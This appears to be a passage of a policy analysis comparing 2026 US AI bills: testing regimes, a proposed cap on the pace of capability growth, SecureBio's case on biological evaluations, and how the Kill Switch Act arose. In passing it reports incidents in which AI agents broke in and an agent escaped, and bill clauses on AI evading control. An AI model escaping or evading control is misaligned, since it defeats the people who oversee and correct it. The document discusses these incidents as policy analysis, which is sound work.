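| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| What a developer needs | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Models that meet federal safety standards |
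| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | CAISI may set them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The last row shows how fast the politics changed. July's FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The September coalition had asked the Senate for binding standards set by government, compulsory independent evaluation and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to offering all three. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would have overridden some state law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that Anthropic's draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

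All three December bills depend on an ability to test models, and the early institutions have a mixed record on this. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI far more power than it has ever had. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representative George Whitesides and colleagues, would give CAISI a new subject by directing it to track how far AI systems are developing their successors, according to Whitesides's office. Without a testing body already in place, legislators would have had to create one first. Yet when the White House wanted a test of dangerous models in June, it put the National Security Agency in charge of the classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. The standards agency that houses CAISI had a role only in other work under the order.

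Hardly any independent verification organisations exist. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have had to hire one to assess them continuously. The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to calculate, and a developer could always claim large benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the market for such assessments would take years to develop, while the bill would override state law immediately.

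The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty about another federal proposal. It suggests that a government team might be quicker and more independent than a new private market, because there are only about five frontier developers to assess. But any requirement for government tests before release would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

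### A limit on speed

The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs to model development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and they call the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of progress.

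Weapons rules offered no template for a limit on the speed of AI development, because a weapons threshold applies to what one model can do, such as coaching a novice through making a virus. A company could break a speed limit over a series of models, none of them dangerous by itself. The idea of a speed limit came from people worried about AI that improves itself. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Whitesides's office presents his bill as a direct response to the statement.

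Such a limit would be hard to enforce. Suppose CAISI barred Anthropic from improving its models more than 1.5 times as fast as in a chosen earlier period. METR's main estimate of the company's acceleration was about twofold, which would exceed the limit. But METR also found that other reasonable ways of analysing the same internal index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so Anthropic could choose a method that showed compliance. A cap on the computing power used for experiments would be easier to check, although better algorithms could offset the cap.

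The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028.

### Is the government ready for a "Bio Mythos"?

SecureBio thinks Washington could face the same kind of surprise in biology and would handle it worse. It calls this a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model gains dangerous biological abilities and officials have to decide quickly how to respond.

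Its argument starts from a difference between hacking and biology. A model can find a software flaw, write the code to exploit it and carry out the attack, all inside a computer where testers can watch. Biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and equipment and then succeed in a laboratory. The biological danger will therefore probably grow gradually as models help people with more of the work, without crossing a single clear line. Officials may disagree about what counts as dangerous and when a model has reached that point.

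Models are meanwhile improving. SecureBio combines several tests, on skills such as solving laboratory problems and writing code for laboratory machines, into one Bio Capabilities Index, and scores have risen clearly across generations of models. It proposes three remedies:

- Independent groups should test the biological abilities of any model that the government buys or uses. Developers that submit to tests and fix what they find should get some protection from lawsuits.
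- Technical bodies should standardise the tests, so that a score means the same for one model as for another.
- Developers should by default keep advanced biological abilities from users whose identity they have not verified, under one national standard instead of each company's own rules.

SecureBio makes such tests, so it has an interest in this. A low score on the index can also mean either that a model knows little or that it has good safeguards, since some newer models score below older ones because they refuse risky questions. One reader asked in reply how anyone would show that a model with a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The question is fair, since high test scores did not translate into laboratory success in the Active Site trial.

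SecureBio also overrates the thresholds and warning signs for cyber risk. It argues that the thresholds were better defined and the warning signs clearer, but officials still improvised when Fable came out. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that there are no agreed methods for evaluating CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or self-improving AI. As SecureBio admits, better tests would not settle who has the authority to declare a threshold crossed or what should follow.

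The central complaint still holds up well, because officials and companies had been talking about AI and bioweapons since 2023 and by 2026 had no shared public standard for deciding whether a model was dangerous in biology. Some of the work on such a standard may be secret. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* credits the federal government with expertise in CBRN defence, classified intelligence and secure computers that no company can match. But the June order did not apply that expertise to a biological benchmark, and the companies' own thresholds differ.

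This is a problem for both the stepping-stone view and the distraction view. Weapons testing cannot have given autonomy testers a finished method to copy, because nobody had finished one. But if weapons had absorbed the government's attention at the expense of everything else, one would expect more results from the work on them. Weapons seem to have made up a larger share of speeches than of spending.

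### Would similar bills have come anyway?

The Kill Switch Act is the best evidence that legislators would have addressed autonomy risks without earlier policy on weapons. Lieu and Moran introduced it within weeks of the OpenAI break-in, and its main provisions draw very little on weapons policy. The bill would require developers to be able to shut a system down, to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, and to preserve model weights and other records for investigators. News of the agents in July would have been enough to suggest these requirements. Hawley and Blumenthal had also shown in 2025 that legislators could define loss of control without starting from weapons.

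A comparison of two responses to Mythos is better evidence for the other side. In early June, House members working from a Californian model published a draft whose core went on to cover weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control. The same week, the president signed an order under which hacking ability alone decides which models the government examines. Both groups had seen the same news, but the Californian text covered more risks than the news did, while the administration had revoked Biden's order, which contained a similar list. So the inherited definition probably did make the House bill broader, before an agent escaped and gave drafters an obvious reason to include escape.

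The comparison is imperfect because the administration disliked regulation and might have written a narrow, voluntary order whatever texts it had to draw on. The comparison also shows the value of a list that includes loss of control, which differs from the value of starting with weapons. California's clause on evading control did not depend on its clause about CBRN weapons, though it is much harder to say whether enough legislators would have voted for the control clause alone.

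Even without the earlier laws and institutions, the incidents would very probably have led Congress to write some bill about AI agents in 2026. That bill would probably have looked more like the Kill Switch Act, with a narrow set of duties meant to prevent a repeat of the last disaster, and a broader bill would have taken longer. The work on weapons contributed to this head start, mainly by helping CAISI survive a change of government and giving politicians such as Cruz a familiar reason to support federal controls. It contributed little to the proposals that go furthest on autonomy, which came from people who had been worried about loss of control all along.
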